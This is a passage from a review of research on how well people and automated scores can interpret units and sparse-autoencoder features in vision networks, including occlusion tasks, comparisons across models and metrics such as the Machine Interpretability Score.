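Researchers often look at photographs and visualizations side by side, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recommended combining them. The two units with reversed scores are one reason this might work, since people could use whichever set was clearer. Borowski and colleagues left the combination for later research, and Zimmermann and colleagues tested it in 2021 with five photographs and four visualizations. People did no better than with photographs alone, though this was in the task with partly covered images.

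Colin and colleagues also combined the two in their 2026 study of vision transformers. Every participant saw one visualization of a feature, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps of where the feature was active in each photograph. People could often use these to point to the feature in a new image. For a standard vision transformer, the median score was 86 on a scale where 50 is chance. Because everyone had all three aids, the score can't show whether the visualization helped beyond the photographs and heatmaps.

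## Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In the experiments described so far, a person can pick the right photograph for the wrong reason, like the viewer who mistakes a bird detector for a branch detector. This is less likely when both options are copies of one photograph of a bird on a branch, one with a square hiding the bird and the other with a square hiding the branch. A viewer who thinks the detector responds to branches will wrongly pick the copy with the hidden bird. The copies also share their lighting, setting and composition, so looking for the option that most resembles the reference images helps much less.

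Visualizations should do well on such a test. Dogs' eyes and faces appear together in nearly every photograph of a dog, so exemplars may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* claimed that optimization separates causes from whatever accompanies them. If so, the visualization of an eye detector should show eyes without the rest of the face. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2021, prompted by comments on their earlier laboratory study from reviewers and others, including Chris Olah. They reasoned that anyone who knows what causes an activation should be able to predict the effect of an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the image.

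### The covered photographs

The researchers started from a photograph *x* that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1. For every possible position of a 90 by 90 pixel patch, they made a copy of the photograph with the patch filled with the average color of the pixels it hid. They kept the copy with the lowest activation, *x*<sub>low</sub>, and the copy with the highest, *x*<sub>high</sub>. Participants saw the original photograph, the two copies and the reference images, and had to pick *x*<sub>high</sub>. All the reference images activated the unit strongly, so participants couldn't answer by matching a copy to weakly activating references, as they could in the earlier task.

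The study covered 18 units, chosen at random from two of the parallel branches in each of the nine Inception modules. Five groups of 50 crowd workers differed in the reference images they saw. One group saw nine visualizations, one saw nine photographs, and one saw five photographs and four visualizations. Another saw photographs blurred everywhere except in one square, placed where it kept the activation as high as possible. The clear square should direct people to the part that matters. The last group saw no reference images. Each worker answered 18 main trials. The two lead researchers, Zimmermann and Borowski, also answered all the trials in all five conditions, and their expert scores were meant to indicate how well a person could do.

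A photograph with a gray or brown square on it is not quite natural, so the network might respond to it oddly. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five most likely categories with and without the patch and found that they overlapped for 97.8 percent of the images. This rules out a major disruption of the network, but it is weaker evidence about any single unit.

### Visualizations did no better than photographs

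The table gives the published results. The ranges are two standard errors either way, and the last column measures how often crowd workers gave the same answer.

| Reference images | Crowd workers, % correct | Experts, % correct | Crowd workers' seconds per trial | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualizations | 67 ± 4 | 69 ± 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| Photographs | 67 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 | 6.1 | 0.33 |
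| Photographs and visualizations | 67 ± 3 | 68 ± 4 | 7.8 | 0.29 |
| Partly blurred photographs | 66 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 | 9.0 | 0.24 |
| None | 60 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 | 3.9 | 0.28 |

The paper's abstract reports 68 percent for visualizations, and its main text reports 67. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. Visualizations raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, but photographs helped just as much. If people would have been right 60 percent of the time without the visualizations, the correction for guessing used earlier gives (0.67 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.18, which means the visualizations supplied the answer in fewer than one in five trials.

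In the online repeat of the earlier task, participants scored 19 points higher with photographs than with visualizations. That advantage disappears here, as one would expect if much of it came from the resemblance between reference and query photographs. However, the new task is also much harder, which tends to shrink all differences. The experts still scored four points higher with photographs, but there were only two of them.

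People who saw no reference images were right well over half the time, presumably because they guessed that a unit responds to whatever is most prominent in the photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues worked out how well several such rules would do:

- Always keeping the center of the photograph visible gives 49 percent, no better than chance.
- Keeping visible the region where people are most likely to look, according to a model of human gaze, gives 61 percent.
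- Covering the region with less variation in its pixels, such as blue sky, gives 63 percent.
- Keeping the main object visible also gives 63 percent.

For the last rule, three of the researchers judged by eye which patch hid more of the main object. They were unsure in 58 of the 180 trials, often because there was no clear main object, and the analysis replaced those answers with coin flips. When the researchers took the majority vote of the three judges instead, the rule scored 70 percent. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so that figure isn't fairly comparable with the scores of single participants. But even at 63 percent, the rule scored within four points of people who had studied nine visualizations of the unit, although it uses no information about the unit.

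### Where people agreed, and which trials were easier

The agreement measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of trials on which two people gave the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. People who saw visualizations agreed with one another about half as much as people who saw nothing. One plausible explanation is that people without references all fall back on the same guess about the main object, while visualizations draw them away from it in different directions. Those who saw photographs agreed most with one another, and agreed even more with the rule based on human gaze (0.40). So some of them may have used the photographs mainly to confirm what they would have guessed anyway.

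Accuracy varied far more between units than between kinds of reference image. For most units it was only a little above chance. People did well on one unit in mixed5a that seems to respond to yellow and black, a combination easy to see in both the reference images and the covered photographs. They did clearly worse than chance on a unit in mixed3b, and it isn't obvious from any of the images what that unit detects.

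The trials also varied in how much the position of the patch mattered. The researchers measured this with the relative activation difference,

$$\Delta = \frac{a(x_{\text{high}}) - a(x_{\text{low}})}{a(x)}.$$

People tended to do better when Δ was larger, especially for units in the branch that begins with pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood. For those units, the rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60, depending on the reference images, and it was 0.43 even for people who saw none. A larger Δ therefore seems to make the general guess more accurate, perhaps because the patch that lowers the activation most is then more likely to hide the main object.

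### How much weight the result can bear

The study found no evidence that visualizations give people a better causal understanding than photographs do, but it could have missed a moderate advantage. The difference between visualizations and photographs is uncertain by about five points either way (combining the two ranges in the table), which is large compared with a total benefit of seven points.

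Some of the seven-point benefit could also come from stricter selection or more practice. Before the main trials, crowd workers who saw reference images had to get a block of four practice trials completely right within five attempts. Workers without references did not, because their practice trials had no obvious right answer. The same two experts did every condition and also gained seven points, which suggests that the screening isn't the whole explanation. But they did the condition without references before the other four, so they already knew the photographs when they saw the visualizations.

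A more serious problem is the size of the patch. It is 40 percent as wide and as high as the image, so it covers 16 percent of the area. In many photographs, a patch of that size over a dog's eye would also hide much of its face. The researchers compared the most damaging position with the least damaging one, which will often be over grass or a wall. A person who thinks the unit detects eyes and a person who thinks it detects faces would then give the same answer. Many trials therefore probably couldn't show whether visualizations help people tell if a unit responds to eyes or to faces, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed size and shape limits how precisely the patch can cover what matters, and suggest more complex interventions for later studies.

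This makes the tie between photographs and visualizations less informative than it appears, but it doesn't explain the low scores. Anyone who understood that the unit responds to some part of a dog should easily tell a face from a patch of grass, yet people were wrong in a third of the trials.

It is also unclear what score would count as good because, as with the harder query images in the earlier task, nobody knows how well a person with a perfect description of the unit would do. The experts' best result was 73 percent, only 13 points above the crowd workers who had no references. The covered photographs were all among the 20 that activated a unit most strongly, out of about 600,000, so the results don't show whether people can predict the effects of interventions on ordinary photographs.

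### Later versions of the task

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, adapted the task to compare visualization methods. They used three networks, including ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and explained output units, which each stand for a named category such as "peacock" or "broccoli". In a pilot with 42 people and the original patch positions, participants who saw no visualizations were right in 83 percent of trials. The less damaging patch often fell on the background, which made the answer obvious. This happens more readily with output units because they stand for objects, so choosing the image that keeps the main object visible works well. For the main experiment, the researchers moved the less damaging patch onto a different object or a different part of the same object.

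The researchers analyzed answers from 174 people, after dropping 17 who had scored significantly below chance. Visualizations made with MACO, the researchers' own method, helped significantly, but those made with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not. MACO fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in natural images and optimizes only how the frequencies line up. The better of two versions of MACO raised the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) by 0.92 over no visualizations, which would take a person from 60 percent correct to about 79 percent.

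The reported differences imply a gain of about 0.26 for the older recipe. The rise from 60 to 67 percent in the 2021 study is about 0.30 on the same scale. The two studies therefore estimate similarly small benefits, although only one found a significant effect. MACO's result is more encouraging, but a participant who recognizes broccoli in the picture can answer without knowing anything else about the unit. The experiment did not test inner units, which may not match anything with a familiar name, and it had no group that saw photographs as references.

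Görgün and colleagues followed the same protocol with 42 people and did include nine inner units of ResNet-50. Participants were right 95 percent of the time with VITAL, the researchers' own method, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with the older recipe. The paper gives no score for people without visualizations. This omission matters because such people reached 83 percent in a pilot, so easy trials may explain much of the high scores.

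### Interventions that produce explanations

More recent work mostly uses interventions to produce explanations, and tests them in some other way. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, studied sparse autoencoder features in the vision encoder of a model that takes both images and text. They gave the encoder a blank white image, added one feature's direction to its activations, and asked the attached language model what it saw. For one feature, a description based on exemplars mentioned a bird perched on a branch, while steering produced a description of intertwining branches with berries. The intervention seems to have resolved the familiar confusion between bird and branch.

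On average, however, steering alone did worse than exemplars on most measures. One measure is the probability that an image generated from the description activates the feature more than a random photograph does. For the encoder of Google's Gemma 3, this was 0.68 with steering, 0.79 with exemplars that had the active regions marked, and 0.84 with both. All the measures were automatic, and none tested human predictions.

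In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) raise or lower a feature inside the encoder and use a decoder to reconstruct the image from the altered activations. A viewer can then see the effect, such as a bird's tail becoming whiter. Their test resembles the forced-choice task, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra replaces the participant and chooses which of two similar photographs activates the feature more. Showing the model the reconstructions alongside strongly and weakly activating examples raised its accuracy in seven of eight settings, by at most 1.8 points. The reconstructions also don't always preserve the intended change. When the researchers fed them back into the encoder, features of individual image patches had moved in the intended direction only 64 percent of the time.

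*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a small user study in which people predicted feature activity. The 21 initial participants studied five strongly activating photographs for each of two autoencoder features, one for bare branches and one for water, and then rated how active the feature would be in 16 regions of each new image. The new images were unaltered, so a participant who mistook something that usually appears alongside the cause for the cause itself could still score well.

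## Whether larger and newer models have more interpretable units

Most of the experiments described so far used InceptionV1, which has 6.8 million parameters (learned weights). Later vision models are much larger and learn from far more images, and Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave two reasons to hope that this makes their units easier to interpret. First, models trained on more data are more like people in which images they get right and wrong. They may therefore rely on features that people use too, which a person would recognize more readily. Second, if a small network spreads its features over combinations of units (superposition) because it has too few units, a larger one might be able to give each feature its own unit.

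The argument about superposition depends on the number of features staying roughly the same. A larger network may use its extra units to represent more features, so each unit could still represent as many features as before.

### Nine models

To find out, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the forced-choice task on nine models. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from over 1,900 people. The models allow several comparisons:

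| What differs | Models |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | InceptionV1 (6.8 million) up to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width and depth | InceptionV1, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Building blocks | ConvNeXt-B (convolutions), ViT-B (a vision transformer) |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B (about 1 million labeled photographs), CLIP versions of both (400 million captioned images) |
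| Adversarial training | ResNet-50 with and without it |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because the CLIP models learned to match images with captions, while the others learned to sort images into categories.

Making the visualizations comparable across models took extra work, because earlier researchers had tuned the usual settings for InceptionV1 and those settings worked badly on other models. The best values sometimes differed even between two units in the same layer. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore set two of them automatically. They ran the optimizer for at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the gradient was no longer shrinking. They also searched for the largest weight on the term that rewards differences between a unit's visualizations at which every image still activated the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. They started at a weight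 of 1, multiplied it by ten until the images activated the unit too weakly, and then narrowed down the value in six more steps.

The researchers published the answers as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It includes each person's choice, confidence and reaction time, along with the images they saw. It also includes answers that failed the quality checks, marked as such, for people who want to develop automated measures.

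### What made a difference

People given photographs as references were right about 80 percent of the time for every model. They did best on InceptionV1, the oldest and smallest model, and worse on both ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Most of the differences between models were not statistically significant, and Zimmermann and colleagues considered none of them practically relevant. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but neither the more accurate models nor those whose decisions were most like people's were easier to interpret.

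Every model scored lower with visualizations as references than with photographs, and the scores with visualizations fell as the models' accuracy rose. This decline may be partly due to the visualization method, rather than to newer networks having units that are harder to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted two settings for each model but otherwise used the method others had developed for InceptionV1, which may produce poorer visualizations for other networks.

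Adversarial training was the only design choice that clearly helped. It made ResNet-50's visualizations easier to use, and people scored significantly higher with them than with those of any other model except InceptionV1. The models differed little when people saw photographs instead, so the training probably made the visualizations clearer without making the units much simpler. That helps people who work with visualizations, but it is not a reason to think that robust networks have more understandable units.

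Units in later layers were easier to interpret in the two CLIP models, but depth mattered little in the other seven. The rank correlation between a layer's position and its average score was 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.64 for the CLIP transformer, compared with values between −0.16 and 0.28 for the others. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers more interpretable and early layers less so. If they are right, an average over the whole network would hide an effect of scale.

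Scores varied much more between units than between models. The researchers expected people to find it easier to interpret units that respond to one small area of an image rather than all over it, and units that are rarely active, but neither property reliably predicted which units were easy. A high score with photographs also didn't guarantee a high score with visualizations. The correlation between the two was 0.37 for InceptionV1 and only 0.11 for ResNet-50, although noise in single-unit scores would weaken any such correlation.

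These results cover a limited range of model sizes. ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many parameters as InceptionV1, but the largest vision model at the time, which was unreleased, had 22 billion, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B. Zimmermann and colleagues thought that testing larger models was unlikely to change their conclusion. They later scored 835 models automatically in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). InceptionV1 again ranked first, and more accurate models tended to score lower on interpretability.

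### Are single units the right thing to compare?

The 2023 comparison assumes that features line up with individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that people did much better than chance, so studying single units can't be entirely misguided. That is a fair point, but a test of units can still rank a network too low. If one network gives most features their own unit and another spreads them across several, the second network's units will be hard to interpret even if its features are just as easy to understand.

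Colin and colleagues tested this in 2024 with ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older network with 16 layers. They took 80 units from each and looked for a clearer direction near each one. For a given unit, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most and arranged the whole layer's activations on them in a matrix *A*, with one row per photograph. They then approximated it as

$$A \approx Z D^\top,$$

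where neither *Z* nor *D* may contain negative numbers. Each of the ten columns of *D* is a "dictionary element", a weighted combination of the layer's units, and *Z* records how strongly each photograph expresses each element. The researchers kept the element that was most often the strongest. Participants then did the forced-choice task with photographs chosen for either the unit or its element. To make elimination harder, the contrasting photographs came from the same or related categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 95 percent confidence intervals.

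| Network | Single units | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 ± 1.6 | 85.1 ± 1.4 |
| VGG16 | 77.1 ± 1.6 | 81.5 ± 1.5 |

The elements were easier to interpret than the units in both networks, especially in deeper layers. People found the two networks' units equally interpretable, but they found ResNet-50's elements significantly more interpretable than the other network's. ResNet-50's elements were also spread over more units, as one would expect if it had more superposition.

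So the choice between units and combinations of units can affect a comparison of models. It is less clear whether ResNet-50 is the more interpretable network. Its lead is 3.6 points, and the intervals appear to reflect differences between participants, not which 80 elements the researchers happened to pick. If elements vary as much as units did in the 2023 pilot (standard deviation 0.15), the choice of elements alone makes the difference between two networks uncertain by about 4.6 points either way. The nine-point gain within ResNet-50 is more certain because the researchers matched each element to a unit.

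*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that single units in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most.

### Six vision transformers

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues no longer tested single units or used a forced choice. They compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on images with category labels. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, are foundation models, which are trained on large, general image collections and can be used for many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone.

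The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model, which gave 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others. They then picked 559 ImageNet photographs from different broad categories and took the three features that contributed most to each model's classification of each photograph. Some features came up repeatedly, so the number of distinct features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

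All participants saw the combination described earlier: a visualization of the feature (made with MACO), nine photographs and their heatmaps. Some of them then got a new photograph and had to click where they expected the feature to appear. The score depends on a heatmap of the new photograph. Let *q* be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and *m* the corresponding share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

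$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q}{2m} & \text{if } q < m,\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{q-m}{2(1-m)} & \text{if } q \ge m. \end{cases}$$

If the mean lies at percentile 0.70 and the person clicks on a pixel at percentile 0.85, the click is halfway between the mean and the maximum in rank, so the score is 0.5 + 0.15/0.60 = 0.75. A click exactly at the mean scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call chance.

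But a person clicking at random would average less than 0.5. In this example, 70 percent of random clicks would land below the mean and score 0.25 on average, and the other 30 percent would average 0.75, for an overall average of 0.40. The more a feature concentrates on a small area, the higher its mean usually ranks, and the lower this overall average becomes. The scale is therefore not quite as uniform across models as intended, and if anything it scores models with concentrated features too low.

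Other participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how similar a description is to image crops from around the feature's strongest activations, as measured by a CLIP model. Unrelated descriptions and images score about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as measured by a language model that compares sentences.

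The table gives the median scores. Its last two columns show each model's accuracy on ImageNet and how often the model matches people's judgments of which objects are broadly similar. Both columns come from a shorter report on the click task, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026).

| Model | Click score, % | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | ImageNet accuracy, % | Broad similarity, % |
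|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0 | 40.8 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on the click score and on both measures of the descriptions, agreement and plausibility. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although its click score and agreement were the lowest. The only comparison of size is between ViT-S and ViT-B. ViT-B, the larger model, did better on clicks and agreement and equally well on plausibility. This is very weak evidence that larger models have more interpretable units, because it comes from one pair of models.

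### How firm is the supervised model's lead?

ViT-B's lead in the click task depends partly on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps made another way, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and its lead over CLIP from 6.3 to 1.6. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind. The descriptions, which depend less on the heatmaps, also favor ViT-B. Overall, DINOv2 and SigLIP are clearly harder to interpret than ViT-B, and DINOv3 and CLIP are probably somewhat harder.

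The study also doesn't address a possible bias. Someone who has learned nothing about a feature can still click on the most prominent object. Such guesses probably explain why people without any references did better than chance with the partly covered photographs. Guessing this way may work better for ViT-B, which learned to name the object in a photograph, than for models that also learned about backgrounds and surroundings. Colin and colleagues criticized the forced-choice task for having a different baseline in each model, so it would have been worth including a group that clicked without seeing an explanation, but they report none.

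The comparison also relies on the autoencoders. Colin and colleagues assume that each feature stands for a single concept. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes 27 autoencoders trained on a supervised transformer, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Two measures of their features' interpretability, one based on similar images and the other on a language model's predictions, did not correlate. When Colin and colleagues retrained their own autoencoders from a different random start, only about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared. But leaving out the unstable features changed no model's click score by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead.

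### What predicts interpretability

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability. They compared models' interpretability scores with their accuracy on ImageNet, their ability to label every region of an image, and their ability to tell which patches belong to the same object. None of the correlations was significant. But with only six models, an ordinary correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a strong relationship.

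They report two properties that did predict interpretability. One is agreement with people about broad similarity, which researchers test by showing three pictures and asking which is least like the other two. A model does well if it picks the same picture as people do, such as the grass when the other two show a buffalo and a spider. This agreement had a correlation of 0.84 with the click score. Agreement about fine visual differences, such as those between two kinds of butterfly, did not predict the scores.

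The contrast between capability and broad similarity is weaker than it looks. Colin and colleagues report correlations of −0.48 for ImageNet accuracy and 0.84 for broad similarity. They call these Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models, but recalculating from their table gives these values only with the Pearson formula. The true rank correlations are about −0.75 and 0.77, nearly equal in size, and neither is significant. CLIP and DINOv3 differ by only 0.1 points on the click score, and swapping their order would change the correlations to about −0.55 and 0.60. On these figures, the argument that more accurate models are less interpretable is about as strong as the argument that models with humanlike categories are more interpretable.

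The other property is locality, meaning how far a feature's activity concentrates on a small part of the image. For a heatmap *x* with *n* pixels, the researchers measured it as

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values and ‖*x*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. *H* is 0 if the activity is equal everywhere and 1 if it is all in one pixel. Locality correlated with the click score at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82. This makes intuitive sense, since a feature confined to a dog's ear gives a person something definite to point at and name. DINOv3 fits the pattern too. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and its click score is almost nine points above DINOv2's at nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet.

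The evidence for locality is better than the evidence for broad similarity, but it still consists of six model averages, and Colin and colleagues tested many other properties. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relationship among the units within each model and found nothing reliable. They used a different measure of concentration and a different task, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Comparing the thousands of individual features in the 2026 data would be a much stronger test than comparing six models.

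The 2026 scores can't separate the effect of the visualizations from that of the photographs and heatmaps. The 2023 human comparison across models is still the best one for visualizations alone.

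## Automated scores in place of human raters

The 2023 comparison of nine models cost at least $12,000 for about 130,000 responses, or roughly nine cents each. At that rate, collecting 30 responses for each of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units would cost more than $25,000, and InceptionV1 is a small network. Comparing hundreds of networks, or following one through training, requires a cheaper method, so several groups have tried to predict automatically how easily people would interpret a unit.

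### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the best-tested of these measures in 2024. It keeps the forced-choice task but replaces the participant with DreamSim, a model fine-tuned on human judgments of how similar two images look. DreamSim runs both images through several vision networks and computes the cosine similarity of the outputs.

Call the strongly and weakly activating query images *q*⁺ and *q*⁻, and the two sets of nine reference images *E*⁺ and *E*⁻. The program averages a query's similarity *f* to all the images in a set, and then calculates how much closer the query is to the strongly activating set than to the other:

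$$s(q,E)=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{e\in E} f(q,e),\qquad \Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-).$$

The predicted probability of a correct choice depends on how the two queries compare:

$$p=\sigma\bigl(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 trials. The researchers fitted only α, which sets how confident the predictions are, to human answers, using 5 percent of the units from the 2023 study. The paper gives α as 0.16, which can't be right for the formula as printed. Cosine similarities never exceed 1, so *p* could never exceed 0.66, but the paper reports scores of 0.99. Presumably the program divides by 0.16. Suppose the correct query has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strongly activating references and 0.3 to the others, while the wrong query has 0.3 and 0.4. The difference is then 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3, and *p* is about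 0.87.

Scoring every unit of a network takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, on average.

### How well it predicts human answers

The automated and human averages for whole models correlated at 0.98, but this is weak evidence that the automated score can put nine similar models in the right order. The correlation covers 14 experimental conditions, because people had judged two of the nine models in several settings. The human averages range from about 0.6 to 0.9 across these conditions, although all nine models scored about 0.8 in the standard version with photographs. Much of the correlation probably comes from the harder query images, which lower both scores. LPIPS, an older similarity model, did just as well on this test, even though it was much worse at predicting scores for single units (a correlation of about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for DreamSim).

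The correlation of 0.80 for single units is more impressive because human scores based on 30 answers are noisy. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that this noise would limit even an excellent predictor to a correlation of about 0.82.

They also tested the score on units that people hadn't yet judged. For both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged about 0.6. They then gave the usual task to 236 crowd workers. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen ones, and worst on the low-scoring ones, and the differences were significant. The correlation between the scores and people's performance was 0.85, though choosing units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to get. The experiment is good evidence that the score can find very easy and very hard units,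 but it is less informative about the units in the middle.

The results above all used photographs as reference images. With feature visualizations, the correlation between model averages was 0.95, but the paper reports no correlation for single units. This omission is important because, in the 2023 study, a unit's human score with photographs poorly predicted its score with visualizations. A high Machine Interpretability Score based on photographs is therefore little reason to trust the unit's visualization.

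### Results from 835 models

The researchers scored more than 70 million units. They estimated that people would have cost over a billion dollars. (Nine cents a response and 30 responses per unit would come to about $190 million, which is still out of the question.)

The models' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. That range is barely wider than the ten percentage points that the 2023 study set as a practically relevant difference, so most pairs of models are about equally interpretable by that standard. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, and the models differed mainly in their worst units. Some models had a separate cluster of units scoring just above 0.5, which people would presumably find close to meaningless. Models with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have lower average scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.

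Deeper and wider layers also seemed more interpretable, but averaging layers into groups made both trends look stronger than they are. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and score was 0.85 with the layers averaged into 30 groups and about 0.4 without grouping. For width, it was 0.94 with five groups and 0.26 without grouping. Width may help a little, as the superposition hypothesis would predict, but we can't infer much about a layer's interpretability from its width.

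### What the score inherits from the human task

The score can rise through elimination, just as a participant's can. Rearranging the expression inside the formula makes this clear:

$$\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)=\bigl[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^-,E^+)\bigr]+\bigl[s(q^-,E^-)-s(q^+,E^-)\bigr].$$

The second bracket doesn't involve the strongly activating references. If these were completely uninformative, the first bracket would be about zero, but the score could still be well above 0.5 because the wrong query resembles the weakly activating images. In the example above, elimination accounts for a third of the total. Colin and colleagues found that elimination helps people more with some networks than with others, so it may also distort the automated ranking. Reporting the two brackets separately would be an easy way to measure this.

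The standard score also uses only the most extreme photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated a harder version with query images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, and the scores were much lower.

The score measures whether the images that activate a unit look alike. A ResNet-50 scored above chance before any training, apparently because many of its units responded to color. After one pass through the training images, its average score rose to about 0.93, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognize. If so, the score can fall as a side effect of the network learning something useful.

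This matters for a 2023 proposal by Zimmermann and colleagues to train networks to be interpretable by optimizing an automated measure. The 2024 paper repeats the idea but warns that it could produce networks that score very well while their workings remain obscure, and that people might then trust them too much. It doesn't report such an experiment, but one could go wrong in several ways. A network could keep many simple color detectors and do its more difficult work in combinations of units, which the score ignores. Or a unit's 200 top-ranked photographs could be nearly identical, while the unit responds to something else further down the ranking. Catching either problem would require human tests on new query images, including moderately activating ones.

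### The Monosemanticity Score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured the similarity of a feature's images more directly, without a forced choice. They take a large set of *N* images and rescale the feature's activations so that they run from 0 to 1. For images *n* and *m*, let $\tilde a_n$ and $\tilde a_m$ be these activations, and let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity of the two images according to a separate vision model. The printed formula is

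$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}.$$

The score is meant to give more weight to pairs of images that both activate the feature strongly. A feature that responds only to koalas should score high, and one that responds to both cellphones and rulers should score low.

To check this against human judgment, the researchers showed crowd workers two grids of 16 photographs, each grid from a different feature or unit, and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs, from 71 people in total. The majority agreed with the score in 79 percent of cases. Agreement was only 56 percent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to over 90 percent for the largest differences. (The main text gives 93.5 percent for these, and the appendix 100 percent.)

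The 79 percent agreement depends on how the researchers chose the pairs, which they spread fairly evenly over small and large differences in score. Most features in their autoencoders have low scores, so two features picked at random would usually differ by less, and agreement would probably be lower. The study also asked people to judge similarity, which is what the score calculates, rather than to predict what would activate a feature. It is therefore good evidence that the score captures visual similarity, but only indirect evidence that people would understand a feature with a high score.

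### A score based on captions

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, took a different approach, adapted from a method that OpenAI researchers had published for language models in 2023. It tests whether a description in words is enough to predict a feature's activations:

1. A captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describes each patch of an image in a grid of four by four.
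2. A language model from Google's Gemma family reads the captions for five strongly activating images, together with the feature's activation on each patch, and infers what the feature detects.
3. The language model then reads captions for ten new images, five strongly activating and five random, and uses its inferred concept to predict the activation on each patch.
4. The feature's autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

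In one configuration, the average score was 0.35 and fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled the captions, so the predictions depend on what the patches show. A low score is harder to interpret because the feature may be obscure, the caption may have left out the relevant detail, or the language model may have guessed badly. The captions in the published examples are fairly generic and often mention textures and shapes.

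The small user study of the branch and water features, described earlier, served to validate the score. Sixteen participants gave usable answers. Across 14 test images, the accuracy of their predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the accuracy of the language model's predictions (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The language model did somewhat better than the average participant on both features.

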